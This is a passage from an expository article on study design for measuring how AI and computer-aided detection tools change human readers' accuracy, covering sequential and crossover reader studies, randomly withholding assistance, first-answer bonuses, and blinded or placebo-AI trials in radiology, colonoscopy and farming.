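Readers also spent longer on each radiograph in the sequential design. The median reader spent 22 seconds on the radiograph alone and another 12 once the bone-suppressed image appeared, for a total of 34. When both images were available from the start, the median was 23 seconds, and 21 after five months. The extra 12 seconds might explain why the sequential reading had the highest score. But readers did nearly as well after five months in 21 seconds, although by then they had seen every radiograph before and had more experience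 with the aid.

### What the sequential design gains in precision

Radiologists often score the same image differently from one reading to the next. In 14 cases in the Dutch experiment, a reader gave a lesion the maximum score of 100 with the bone-suppressed image and overlooked the same lesion in another reading with the same image. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly. It was 0.896 between the unaided reading and the assisted one that immediately followed, and 0.719 and 0.715 between the unaided reading and the assisted readings in separate sessions.

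The two separate assisted readings agreed with each other no better, at 0.717. So most of the disagreement between sessions came from people reading the same radiograph differently on different days, not from the aid. A sequential design removes much of this disagreement.

The effect on precision follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. If $A$ is the assisted score and $U$ the unaided one, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and $r$ is the correlation between them, then

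$$\text{Var}(A - U) = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

In the colonography study, the correlation between readers' scores with and without the software was 0.71 for the crossover baseline and 0.94 for the sequential one. The factor $1 - r$ falls from 0.29 to 0.06, so the sequential design makes the variance of the difference nearly five times smaller and its standard error about 2.2 times smaller. The published intervals for segment sensitivity differ by slightly more, with a width of 8.1 points for the crossover design and 3.1 for the sequential one.

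A crossover study would need roughly five times as much data as a sequential one for the same precision, and reading time is expensive. In the Dutch experiment, the sequential design took an average of 192 minutes per reader, compared with 266 for separate sessions.

The narrower interval can also affect whether a result is statistically significant. In the colonography study's per-patient analysis, the area under the curve rose by 0.016 over the crossover baseline, with an interval that includes zero, and by 0.011 over the sequential baseline, with an interval that excludes zero. A company that wants to show an improvement may therefore do better with the sequential design, even though it gives a smaller estimate.

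Some of the extra correlation is not a benefit, because scores also agree closely when people stick to their first answers. A reader who has just committed to "no polyp" may be reluctant to change that answer a minute later, and so would look very consistent. The design would then measure the software's effect precisely, but on people who are less open to it than if they had seen its marks from the start.

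Confidence intervals account for chance but not for bias. If the true gain in segment sensitivity were the crossover estimate of 5.2 points, the sequential interval of 1.5 to 4.6 would exclude it. If the true gain were the sequential estimate of 3.0 points, the wide crossover interval would still include it. A sequential study can therefore produce a precise but biased estimate, and adding readers would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

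How large must the bias be before the noisier design is the better choice? A common way to combine the two kinds of error is to add the square of the bias to the square of the standard error and take the root, which gives the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. If the crossover design has no bias and the sequential design has a bias of $b$ points, they are equally good when

$$\sqrt{0.74^2 + b^2} = 1.93$$

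This gives a $b$ of about 1.8 points. If the bias were smaller than that, the sequential design would usually come closer to the truth in a study of this size. The observed difference between the baselines was 2.2 points, slightly above this threshold, but with an uncertainty of several points.

The larger the study, the less bias it takes to make the crossover design better. With four times as much data, both standard errors halve, and a bias of 0.9 points is enough. A sequential design is therefore reasonable in a small study testing whether an aid helps at all, but harder to justify in a large study meant to measure how much it helps.

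Some recent studies still choose the sequential comparison to avoid differences between sessions. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* had six radiologists read each chest X-ray alone just before seeing the software's marks, and compared readings only within a session to avoid such differences. But the case order was not random, and the analysis did not adjust for reading order or repeated exposure.

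A sequential comparison handles fatigue well. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers' time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a session in each of six reader studies. In three of these, sensitivity fell or specificity rose as the session went on. When the unaided and assisted readings of a case are minutes apart, the reader is about equally tired for both. In a crossover study, she may see a case early in one session and late in the other, so researchers need to vary the order.

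### Matching the design to the use

According to the summary in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, FDA's guidance allows a sequential study for software used as a second reader, meaning that the doctor consults its output only after reading the image alone. The guidance recommends a crossover study for software whose output the doctor sees from the start.

This makes sense for the assisted score, because if doctors will use the software as a second reader, the study should have them do so too. But their answers just before seeing its marks aren't necessarily the right baseline. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how its doctors read when they don't expect its help. A doctor who knows the marks are coming may take less care over her first reading or try to beat them, and either change is an effect of having the software.

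To answer the hospital's question about second-reader software, researchers therefore need to compare the assisted score from the sequential procedure with the unaided score from a separate session. In the colonography study, this comparison gives the 5.2-point gain, with its wide interval. That gain includes any benefit of the second look, which is fair if doctors will also take a second look in practice. The 3.0-point gain measures only how much readers changed their answers once they saw the marks.

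*Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021), a Korean study, avoided the sequential design out of concern that reading order or readers' memory of the images might have biased earlier chest X-ray studies. It used a crossover design with a washout period, in which six observers read 228 radiographs, half of them abnormal, with and without a commercial AI system. With AI, per-image sensitivity rose from 80% to 89%, specificity from 89.3% to 96.6%, and the area under the curve from 0.93 to 0.98.

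These are large gains, and readers can't have produced them by saving their effort for a second attempt at the same image. But this trial had no sequential condition, so it can't show whether the earlier studies were biased, or in which direction. The readers also knew when they were working without the system, so the trial can't rule out other reactions to knowing they would be compared.

Observers also read faster with the AI, taking 6 to 27 seconds instead of 10 to 65. A sequential design can't measure this reduction, because the time spent with the AI is always added to the time spent without it.

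The AI system alone reached an area under the curve of 0.98, the same as the observers with its help. Someone who adopted the system's answers would have matched the assisted score without looking at the images. With software this accurate, the assisted score may hardly depend on how hard people try. If they tried less hard when unaided, nearly all of the resulting drop in their score would then be added to the measured gain, even in a crossover design.

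### The laboratory effect

Both designs put radiologists in a situation unlike their normal work. Dodd, Wagner and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment Methodologies and Statistical Issues for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Lung Nodules*, warned that readers who know they are being studied may behave differently than they would in the clinic. If so, an unaided score from a separate session may be a poor estimate of ordinary unaided work, even if it is free of undercalling.

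Gur and colleagues tested this directly in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists each reread mammograms they had interpreted in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen there. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions to recall women for further tests with those they had made in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. In *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, the same group argues that the effect may limit what we can learn about clinical practice from such studies.

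Radiologists may perform worse in the laboratory because a missed cancer there harms nobody, but they may also have less information than in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that in two earlier studies in which clinical sensitivity was higher, radiologists in the clinic sometimes had computer-aided diagnosis or additional images that were missing from the test. Some of the apparent drop in the laboratory could therefore come from losing this help rather than from reduced effort.

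Soh and colleagues got the opposite result in their own experiment. Ten readers each judged 200 mammograms that they had previously reported in the clinic, without knowing the specific aims of the study. Only five of them could compare the images with the women's earlier mammograms, as readers could in the clinic. Both groups tended to perform better overall in the test than in their original clinical reports, perhaps because sensitivity rose, though the change in sensitivity wasn't statistically significant.

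The way Soh and colleagues chose the mammograms probably contributed to this. They aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had found and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at about 50%. A radiologist who misses a cancer one day may well find it on another, so sensitivity on such a set would probably rise on a second reading even if the test didn't change anyone's behaviour. A separate group of five readers judged one of these sets twice under test conditions, and their median sensitivity was 70% both times.

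In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017), 83 radiologists each read one of four test sets of 109 mammograms. Sensitivity on the test sets was between 72% and 83%, almost the same as when radiologists had read those mammograms in the clinic. Specificity was higher on the test sets (62% to 69%) than in the clinic (47% to 62%). Most of the clinical readings came from radiologists who weren't in the study, so the comparison is better evidence of the average difference between the two settings than of how any one radiologist changes between them.

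Individual radiologists' test results did not predict their performance in practice well. The correlation between test and clinical sensitivity was 0.46 on the harder sets with few cancers and close to zero on sets with more cancers, partly because 15 or 30 cancers are too few to measure one person's sensitivity well.

These studies disagree on whether people do better or worse when they know they are being tested, and the direction affects the measured gain. None of them measured the laboratory effect separately with and without an aid, so we can only calculate whether it cancels out. Suppose again that software leads a radiologist to correct 40% of her errors. If she is right 80% of the time alone in the clinic and 75% in a study, the gain is 8 points in the clinic and 10 in the study. If the study instead makes her more careful, so that she scores 85% alone, the gain in the study is 6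 points.

In this example she doesn't react to the comparison and brings the same study habits to both conditions. The measured gain is still 2 points too high or too low, because the software has more or fewer errors to correct. A crossover design can't remove this bias, since both sessions take place in the study. Researchers would have to compare the unaided scores with the same people's accuracy in ordinary work, on equally difficult cases.

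## Studies that withhold the assistance at random

A sequential study needs far less data than a crossover study, but people give their unaided answers knowing that help will follow. Researchers can make the help less certain by withholding it on randomly chosen cases. They warn people that this will sometimes happen, and each person learns whether help is available for a case only after committing to an unaided answer.

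In a conference talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011), Robert Nishikawa, a medical imaging researcher at the University of Chicago, explained the reasons for withholding the assistance at random. He wanted to know why studies of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms disagreed so much. A 2001 study of nearly 13,000 women found about 20% more cancers with the software, while a larger study in 2004 found only 1.7% more.

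### Two opposite biases in mammography studies

Some of these studies compared the years before and after clinics adopted the software. Nishikawa used a simple example to show why this doesn't work, even though radiologists in the earlier years couldn't have been counting on help. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists find 80 of them that year and the other 20 a year later. Each year they find 100 cancers, 80 new and 20 old. If software halves the number they miss, they find 90 new and 20 old cancers in its first year, or 110 in total. In the second year only 10 old cancers remain, so the total returns to 100. The software still helps radiologists find some cancers a year earlier, but the yearly total is the same as it was without the software.

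The other studies were sequential. In the seven large ones that Nishikawa combined, the software increased sensitivity by 9.3%, with a range of 6.3% to 12.9%. It also increased the number of women recalled for further tests by 12.4%.

Nishikawa described two ways the radiologists' first readings could have distorted these figures. Busy radiologists who know they will get a second chance may do only "a cursory read of the mammogram" before seeing the software's marks, which makes the measured gain too large. Or they may read more carefully than usual, because they don't want colleagues to learn from a published study how many cancers they missed and the software caught. That makes the measured gain too small.

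According to Nishikawa, the literature couldn't show whether one, both or neither of these biases was present. The size of a gain doesn't show this either. *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* (Ridley, 2005) described a British trial in which the software raised a single reader's sensitivity by only 1.3%, while adding a second human reader raised it by 8.2%. The gain from the software may have been small because it found few of the cancers that readers had overlooked, or because the readers overlooked fewer than usual when they were in a trial.

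Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, raise the second possibility about their own data. Eight readers examined about 10,000 old mammograms, noted any abnormalities, and then looked at the software's prompts. The software had failed to mark the cancer in 193 cases, but readers still marked 29 of these for recall. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that taking part in a study may have made the readers more vigilant, or that the result may reflect ordinary variation between readers or improvement in their skills over the seven years since the original readings.

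### The trial that Nishikawa credited

Nishikawa credited a study by Fiona Gilbert's group with a way to discourage cursory first readings. The radiologists got no output from the software in a small fraction of cases. They knew this could happen, so for any mammogram, their own reading might be the only one that counted.

He was probably referring to CADET II, a trial that Gilbert led in England and reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women attending routine screening to three groups in a ratio of 1:1:28. The table gives the group sizes and the cancers found, as AuntMinnie (2008) reported them.

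| How readers examined the mammograms | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading only | 1,152 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Single reading with software only | 1,182 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Both | 28,723 | 227 | 8.0 |

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Detection in Women Undergoing Screening Mammography* reproduces the registered plan, which describes both kinds of reading. In double reading, two people examine the mammogram independently. In single reading with software, one person reports any abnormalities, examines the mammogram again with the software's prompts, and then recommends whether to recall the woman.

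The 3.7% of women who had double reading only would be the small fraction without software that Nishikawa describes. His description fits only if readers didn't know which group a woman was in when they first looked at her mammograms.

The main comparison used the women who had both kinds of reading. Double reading found 199 of their 227 cancers (87.7%), and single reading with software found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with the software. A systematic review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, gives a 95% confidence interval of −7.4 to 6.6 percentage points for the difference in sensitivity, so either method could be several points better.

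CADET II can't show whether readers undercalled, because it compared one reader using the software with two readers, not with the same reader's answer before the prompts appeared. The FDA accepts double reading as a possible control for software that doctors use as a second reader. With this control, a cursory first look doesn't inflate the software's apparent benefit and may even reduce it, because a cancer that the reader skims past and the software doesn't mark stays undetected.

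The group without software is also far too small to provide much evidence about readers' vigilance. With 12 cancers found, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 1,000 women. Two of the trial's 27 readers examined each mammogram in this group, so the average reader came across fewer than one of these cancers in the whole trial. Readers therefore had almost no chance to learn from the consequences of withholding the software, so if withholding it made them more careful, that was because they knew it could happen.

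Nishikawa thought the technique probably removed the bias from cursory readings, but he warned that it could introduce the opposite bias by making radiologists extra vigilant. He preferred a slight underestimate of the software's benefit to an overestimate. That makes sense for a regulator deciding whether to let a product onto the market. It is less clearly right for a company deciding whether its overseers need an AI critic, because an underestimate could lead the company to do without a tool that would have caught serious errors.

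Withholding the assistance at random also does not remove radiologists' wish to look competent, and removing only one of two opposing biases can increase the total error. Suppose skimming lowers unaided accuracy by 4 points, the wish to look competent raises it by 3, and neither affects assisted accuracy. The measured gain is then 1 point too large. If withholding removes only the skimming, the measured gain becomes 3 points too small.

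### The procedure FDA suggests

FDA gives a more explicit version of the technique in its 2022 guidance. The advice isn't binding, and the guidance offers it for cases where the concern about undercalling "is real". It works as follows:

1. For each reader separately, the researchers randomly choose a fraction of the cases to be unaided only.
2. The reader examines a case without the software and records her answer.
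3. Only then does she learn whether she will see the software's output.
4. If she does, she reads the case again with it. If she doesn't, her first answer stands and she moves on.

The researchers randomize separately for each reader so that every case gets an assisted reading from somebody. If they withheld the software from everyone on the same cases, those cases would have no assisted answers, and a few unusually hard or easy ones could distort the comparison. Independent random choices don't fully prevent this, because with three readers and a 50% chance of withholding, an eighth of the cases would still get no assisted reading. A rota avoids the problem. For example, five overseers could judge ten answers, with the critic's comments withheld on a different pair of answers for each overseer, so that every answer gets four assisted judgments.

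People who know how a rota works can sometimes predict when they will have assistance. An overseer who knows that exactly two of her ten answers will come without comments can safely skim the rest once she has had both. Researchers can avoid this by telling people the chance that comments will be withheld rather than the exact number of times, or by using enough cases that nobody keeps count.

The Dutch bone-suppression researchers made a similar suggestion, but few others seem to have followed it. A PubMed search turns up no recent AI study that withholds help this way, although PubMed covers little of computer science, where examples may exist. In the recent chest X-ray study *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, for example, radiologists got the software's help on every case.

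Withholding the help requires more cases, but that is not a good reason to avoid it. Researchers who withhold it on a fifth of the cases need about 25% more cases to get the same number of assisted answers, and those who withhold it on half need about twice as many. In the colonography study, a crossover design would have needed roughly five times as much data as a sequential one for the same precision. By that measure, researchers could withhold the help on up to four-fifths of the cases before the sequential design lost its advantage.

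### How much withholding changes the incentive

The FDA doesn't recommend a particular fraction. The right one depends on how people respond, which none of these studies measured, but a simple calculation shows how much the incentive changes.

Suppose an overseer cares only about her final answer, perhaps because the researchers pay her for it. Her first answer is right with probability $p$. As in the earlier worked example, the AI leads her to correct a fraction $c$ of her errors and never to spoil a right answer. The researchers withhold it with probability $q$. Her final answer is then right with probability

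$$p + (1-q)\,c\,(1-p)$$

If she makes her first answer one point more accurate, her final accuracy rises by

$$1 - (1-q)\,c$$

points. When she works without any prospect of help, the same improvement is worth a full point. It is worth less here because the AI would have corrected some of those errors anyway.

With $c$ at 0.5 and no withholding, a point of extra accuracy on the first answer is worth 0.5 points. If the researchers withhold the AI on a fifth of the cases, it is worth 0.6 points, which is still far from 1. At CADET II's withholding rate of 3.7%, it would be worth 0.52 points. The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger AIs.

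| Chance of withholding | AI corrects 20% of errors | AI corrects 50% | AI corrects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Withholding the assistance matters most when the AI is good, because people then have the least reason to try on their own. But the better the AI is, the more often researchers have to withhold it to give people the same incentive. If an AI corrects 90% of errors, they would have to withhold it almost half the time to give people as much incentive as they have with an AI that corrects 50% of errors and is never withheld.

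The relevant figure is the share of careless errors that the AI corrects, which may be much higher than the share of all errors it corrects. In the mammography study by Gilbert and colleagues, the software put a prompt on 94% of the cancers that the original readers had found in 1996, but on only 17% of those found later. So a reader who skimmed past a cancer that two colleagues would normally have found could expect the software to put a prompt on it. She might still have dismissed the prompt, since 64% of the normal mammograms also had at least one.

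A better incentive doesn't always change what people do. Suppose the overseer gets $1 for each correct final answer and stops working when another minute would earn her less than 4 cents. She is right half the time at a glance. The first minute of study adds 12 percentage points to her accuracy, and the next four add 9, 6, 5 and 3. Working alone, she stops after four minutes with an accuracy of 82%, because a fifth minute would earn her only 3 cents. The table shows what she does if she may then get help from an AI that corrects half of her errors.

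| Chance of withholding | Minutes on the first answer | First-answer accuracy | Accuracy with the AI | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 71% | 85.5% | 14.5 points |
| 20% | 2 | 71% | 85.5% | 14.5 points |
| 50% | 3 | 77% | 88.5% | 11.5 points |
| 80% | 4 | 82% | 91% | 9 points |

Withholding the AI a fifth of the time has no effect on her, because a third minute still earns her less than 4 cents. Real people don't do this arithmetic. Even rare withholding may lead some to read every case as if no help were coming, because that is easier than guessing whether it will. Others may forget that help can be withheld once they have had it for several cases in a row.

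In the calculation, the incentive never exceeds its value in unaided work, however often the researchers withhold the AI. So the extra vigilance that Nishikawa worried about must have another source. Perhaps a radiologist feels tested when she knows that some cases will rest on her judgment alone.

The table also shows that withholding the AI can make assisted accuracy look higher than it would be in everyday use. The company wouldn't normally withhold the AI, so the overseer would spend two minutes on each answer and reach 85.5% accuracy. Without the AI she would reach 82%, so it adds 3.5 points and saves her two minutes per answer, minus the time she takes to read its comments. A study that withholds the AI 80% of the time measures her unaided accuracy correctly, but its assisted figure of 91% is too high because she prepares each answer as if she would probably be on her own. Its 9-point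 gain is a fair estimate of what the AI adds when people keep up their ordinary effort. To estimate the 3.5-point gain, researchers would need assisted answers from people who always get help and unaided answers from people who expect none.

### Paying for the first answer

Researchers can also reward the first answer directly. If a share $w$ of the overseer's pay depends on her first answer and the rest on her final one, then a point of extra accuracy on the first answer is worth

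$$1 - (1-w)\,c$$

of its value in unaided work. This is the same formula, with $w$ in place of $q$. Basing half of the pay on the first answer therefore has the same effect on her incentive as withholding the AI half the time, but she still gives an assisted answer on every case.

A separate bonus for the first answer can restore the full incentive. If $c$ is 0.5, adding 50 cents for a correct first answer to the $1 for a correct final answer makes a point of first-answer accuracy worth as much as it is in unaided work. The overseer in the example would then spend four minutes on her first answer. Paying $1 for each correct answer would make her first answer worth one and a half times as much as usual, and she might try harder than she does alone. To set the bonus correctly, researchers need a rough estimate of $c$, which they could get from a pilot study.

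For online workers who judge hundreds of short answers, paying for first answers is therefore cheaper than frequently withholding the assistance. Professionals are harder to motivate with payments. A radiologist in a screening clinic cares more about her patients and her reputation than about a small bonus, and the researchers may not know for months or years whether she was right. Withholding the assistance works with any motive she has for getting the final answer right, because in some cases her first answer is the final one.

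This advantage depends on the final answer mattering to the radiologist. In CADET II, the answer affected real women. In a laboratory study with old images, no patient benefits from extra care on a withheld case, so withholding the assistance gives the radiologist little more reason to try than she had before. Such a study might need both methods.

Withholding help from real patients also raises an ethical question that paying a bonus doesn't. Withholding it is easier to justify when the patients still get the usual standard of care, as the women in CADET II did with double reading. An AI company that withheld its critic from overseers during real work would need a similar fallback, such as a second person who later checks the answers judged without the critic.

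### Why withheld cases can't reveal the bias

Researchers can't measure undercalling by comparing first answers on withheld cases with first answers on the other cases. The overseer doesn't know whether help will follow until after she commits to a first answer, so she skims both kinds of case equally, if she skims at all. In the worked example with a 50% chance of withholding, her first answers are right 77% of the time on both kinds, so the comparison shows no difference even though she would have scored 82% alone.

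The comparison is still a useful check on the procedure. If first answers are better on withheld cases by more than chance would likely explain, people may have found a way to tell the cases apart. For example, the screen might load more slowly when the critic's comments are ready.

Researchers can also use the withheld cases to estimate how much of the measured gain comes from the second look alone. They could have the overseer reread the answer and revise her judgment without the AI's comments. If she corrects a tenth of her errors this way, and half of them with the comments, then the extra time could account for about a fifth of the AI's apparent benefit. But if she knows she will get a second look, she has another reason to skim the first time, which withholding is meant to discourage.

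To measure undercalling, researchers have to vary what people expect before they answer, as in the oversight version of the trial that Chassang and colleagues proposed. They could tell three groups that the chance of help being withheld is 0%, 50% or 100%, and keep to those chances so as not to deceive anyone. The overseer in the example would then give a correct first answer 71%, 77% or 82% of the time, respectively. The 11-point difference between the 0% and 100% groups is the effect of knowing that help will come.

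Such a study doesn't have to be enormous. With accuracy around 75%, it takes about 1,200 judgments per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and fewer than 250 for an 11-point difference. A real study would need more, because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other.

Researchers could save some of this by varying the chance within each person's session. Before each answer, the screen might show a 10% or 90% chance that the critic's comments will follow. Researchers would then compare the same person's judgments at the two probabilities, so differences in skill cancel out. But people will notice the changing number and may guess what the researchers are testing. Those who want to look conscientious might then deliberately work equally hard whichever number they see.

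If the announced chance of help affects people's unaided judgments, that would show that they respond to the prospect of help. It wouldn't show how they respond to the comparison itself, since an overseer who wants to beat the critic may try equally hard whether its comments follow half the time or every time. Even people who expect no help may feel rivalry or resentment if they know that others are getting it. To separate these reactions from ordinary unaided effort, researchers would need two groups without help, one that knows about the assisted group and one that doesn't.

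## Experiments that vary what participants know or expect

Researchers in medicine, farming and interface design have varied what people believe about the help they get while keeping the help the same. Some of these experiments changed beliefs but little else. A change in belief biases the measured gain only if it also changes how hard people work or how they use the help.

### A sham AI for colonoscopy

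In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for polyps in the colon, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma.

Detection software normally draws a box around a suspected polyp on the doctor's screen, so the doctor knows whether it is in use. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead showed the output on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported any alerts to the doctor. The alerts came from the real system in half of the procedures and from a sham system in the other half, and neither doctor nor patient knew which was running.

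A sham like this works only if it also prompts some reports, because a doctor whose observer stayed silent would soon guess that the system wasn't real. False alarms are common enough with this kind of software that the sham's reports wouldn't stand out. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy.

Doctors found an adenoma in 165 of 484 patients with the real system and in 132 of 478 with the sham. Members of the same team also ran two open trials, in which doctors knew whether they had the software, and reported them in *Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates* (Wang, Berzin and colleagues, 2019) and *The single-monitor trial* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

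| Trial | Did doctors know? | Detection rate without the AI | With the AI | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | 20.3% | 29.1% | 8.8 points |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | 20.9% | 29.0% | 8.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | No | 27.6% | 34.1% | 6.5 points |

The gain was smallest when doctors didn't know about the software, as we would expect if knowing about it inflates the gain. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The gain was 1.6 points larger in the trial by Liu and colleagues than in the blinded trial, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 10 points.

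Without the AI, the detection rate was almost 7 points higher in the blinded trial than in the trial by Liu and colleagues. Doctors may have searched harder because an observer was with them. Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates*, say an independent observer can improve detection but call the evidence limited or controversial. But the rate with the AI was also 5 points higher in the blinded trial, so its patients may simply have had more adenomas.

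Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who knew about the software may have paid more attention out of "competitive spirit", or relaxed and relied on it. Their data show no clear sign of either. Doctors search for polyps while withdrawing the camera, which took an average of 6.62 minutes without the software and 6.71 minutes with it, excluding time for biopsies. They also rated their fatigue about the same with and without the software. However, a doctor can pay less attention without withdrawing the camera any faster, so similar times don't rule out a change in attention.

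### What blinding leaves in place

As in the antidepressant trials, a blind comparison cancels out any effect of belief alone. But a hospital needs a different baseline from the sham group, because doctors in that group still think they may have the software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors working without any system find adenomas in 30% of patients. When they think software may be assisting them, they relax and find adenomas in 27%. With the real system, they find them in 34%. A trial comparing the real system with a sham would measure a gain of 7 points, but a hospital that had no system before would gain only 4. Blinding doesn't remove the undercalling, because doctors in the sham group relax without getting useful help. Researchers would need a third group with no system to detect this.

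The blinded trial kept doctors' beliefs about the software alike in both groups and showed that the software probably still helps. It didn't measure whether the doctors' effort changed.

Blinded trials of this software are rare. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review, classed every trial of detection software it included as unblinded. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, describes the lack of blinding as intrinsic to all such trials, because doctors have to see the software's display. Wang and colleagues showed that blinding is possible if someone else watches the display and tells the doctor what it shows, although a spoken report helps in a slightly different way from a box on the screen. Barkun and colleagues mention a second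 concealed trial, run at several centres.

Trials and studies of this software also disagree with one another for reasons that probably have little to do with blinding:

- *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.
- *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found almost no difference (38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it).
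- A trial with 1,399 participants, summarized in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, found 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without it.
- Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, write that studies of everyday practice have generally found no benefit. Their own study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, and detection rose by 4 points at the sites that got the software, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

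Doctors normally know whether they have the software, both in trials that find a large gain and in trials that find none. That knowledge alone therefore can't explain why the results differ so much.

Barkun and colleagues suggest that the difference between trials and everyday practice comes from how doctors use the software. After the concealed trial, they interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such systems. Some of the most experienced found the alerts distracting and had stopped using them. Trial protocols keep doctors engaged with the software, so their assisted scores may be higher in a trial than in practice. This would inflate the measured gain even if the doctors' unaided work in the trial were the same as usual.

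### The same seed, with and without knowing

Researchers can run the same trial both openly and blind to find out how much of a gain comes from changed effort. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues did this with cowpea farmers in Tanzania (*Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, 2014).

The researchers randomly assigned 583 households to four groups. One group received an improved variety of seed and another a traditional variety, and both knew which they had. The other two groups also received one variety each, but knew only that it could be either. Sellers treat the improved seed with a purple powder that protects it from insects, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed with it too. When they handed out the seed, 96% of farmers in the blind groups said they didn't know which variety they had.

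| | Harvest with improved seed | Harvest with traditional seed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers knew which seed they had | 9.87 kg | 7.24 kg | 2.63 kg |
| Farmers didn't know | 9.91 kg | 9.40 kg | 0.51 kg |

In the open trial, farmers with the improved seed harvested over a third more than farmers with traditional seed. In the blind trial, the type of seed made little difference. Farmers with traditional seed harvested 9.40 kg if they didn't know which type they had, but only 7.24 kg if they did. Bulte and colleagues conclude that changes in effort account for the whole gain in the open trial.

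The researchers could observe only a small part of these changes in farmers' behaviour. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed planted it on smaller plots, which crowds the plants. Farmers who knew they had improved seed more often chose good soil (67% against 47%). Reported labour was similar in all groups. After the researchers adjusted for plot size, soil, labour and other inputs, most of the gap between informed and uninformed users of traditional seed remained. If overseers change their effort in similarly subtle ways, records of how long they spend on each answer could miss most of the change.

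These farmers in effect lowered their unaided results by saving their better resources for something else, which makes sense for someone with several plots. An online worker paid a fixed amount per answer is in a similar position, because time saved on one task can go to another.

However, this evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers had no harvest data for 44% of the households, mostly because those households never planted the seed. In the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, the economist Berk Özler reanalysed the results in an early draft, counting households without a harvest as having harvested zero. The two groups with traditional seed then had almost identical harvests (3.52 kg and 3.51 kg). In a similar analysis for the published paper, Bulte and colleagues still found a 17% gap, but it wasn't statistically significant.

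The estimates are also imprecise. The blind trial's gain of 0.51 kg has a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 3.4 kg, which includes the open trial's gain of 2.63 kg. So changed effort could explain all of the open trial's gain or none of it.

Özler also objected that the purple powder may have led farmers in the blind trial to believe they had improved seed. That would explain why both blind groups harvested about as much as the farmers who knew their seed was improved. The experiment would still show an effect of belief, but the effect would come from farmers believing they had improved seed rather than from being unsure which seed they had.

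A further objection is that a policymaker should care about the open trial's result, because nobody distributes seed without telling farmers what it is. The same applies to a company that gives its overseers a critic, since they will know they have it. But beliefs change with experience. Among farmers who received the improved seed, 58% said their harvest was no better than the year before, and Bulte and colleagues expect that such farmers would put less into this crop next time. Overseers who start out enthusiastic about a critic may also revise their view after seeing a few hundred of its comments.

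Uncertainty about whether a treatment is real can also hide its benefit. In a later experiment with maize, Bulte, Di Falco and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Quality Seeds, Labor Supply, and Economic Returns*, found that improved seed raised harvests among farmers who knew they had it. The benefit was significantly smaller among farmers who weren't sure, mainly because they used their labour differently. An overseer who suspects that a critic's comments are fake might not check them, and a blind trial would then underestimate how much a trusted critic helps.

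### Telling people about an AI that doesn't exist

In a placebo-AI experiment, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when no AI is involved, and measure whether this changes their expectations or their work.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch and colleagues, 2023) reports two such experiments. Participants solved word puzzles and were sometimes told that an AI was adapting the task to them, although there was no AI. They expected to do better with its help and still believed afterwards that it had helped, but their performance did not differ.

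Kloft and colleagues got a different result in 2024, when they had people tell letters apart quickly with and without a sham AI. They told some participants that the AI would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it. Both groups expected to do well with the AI, and both tended to perform better with it than without it. A statistical model of their response times suggested that they were gathering more information before answering. This is closer to a change in effort, and it occurred in the AI condition, where extra effort inflates the measured gain.

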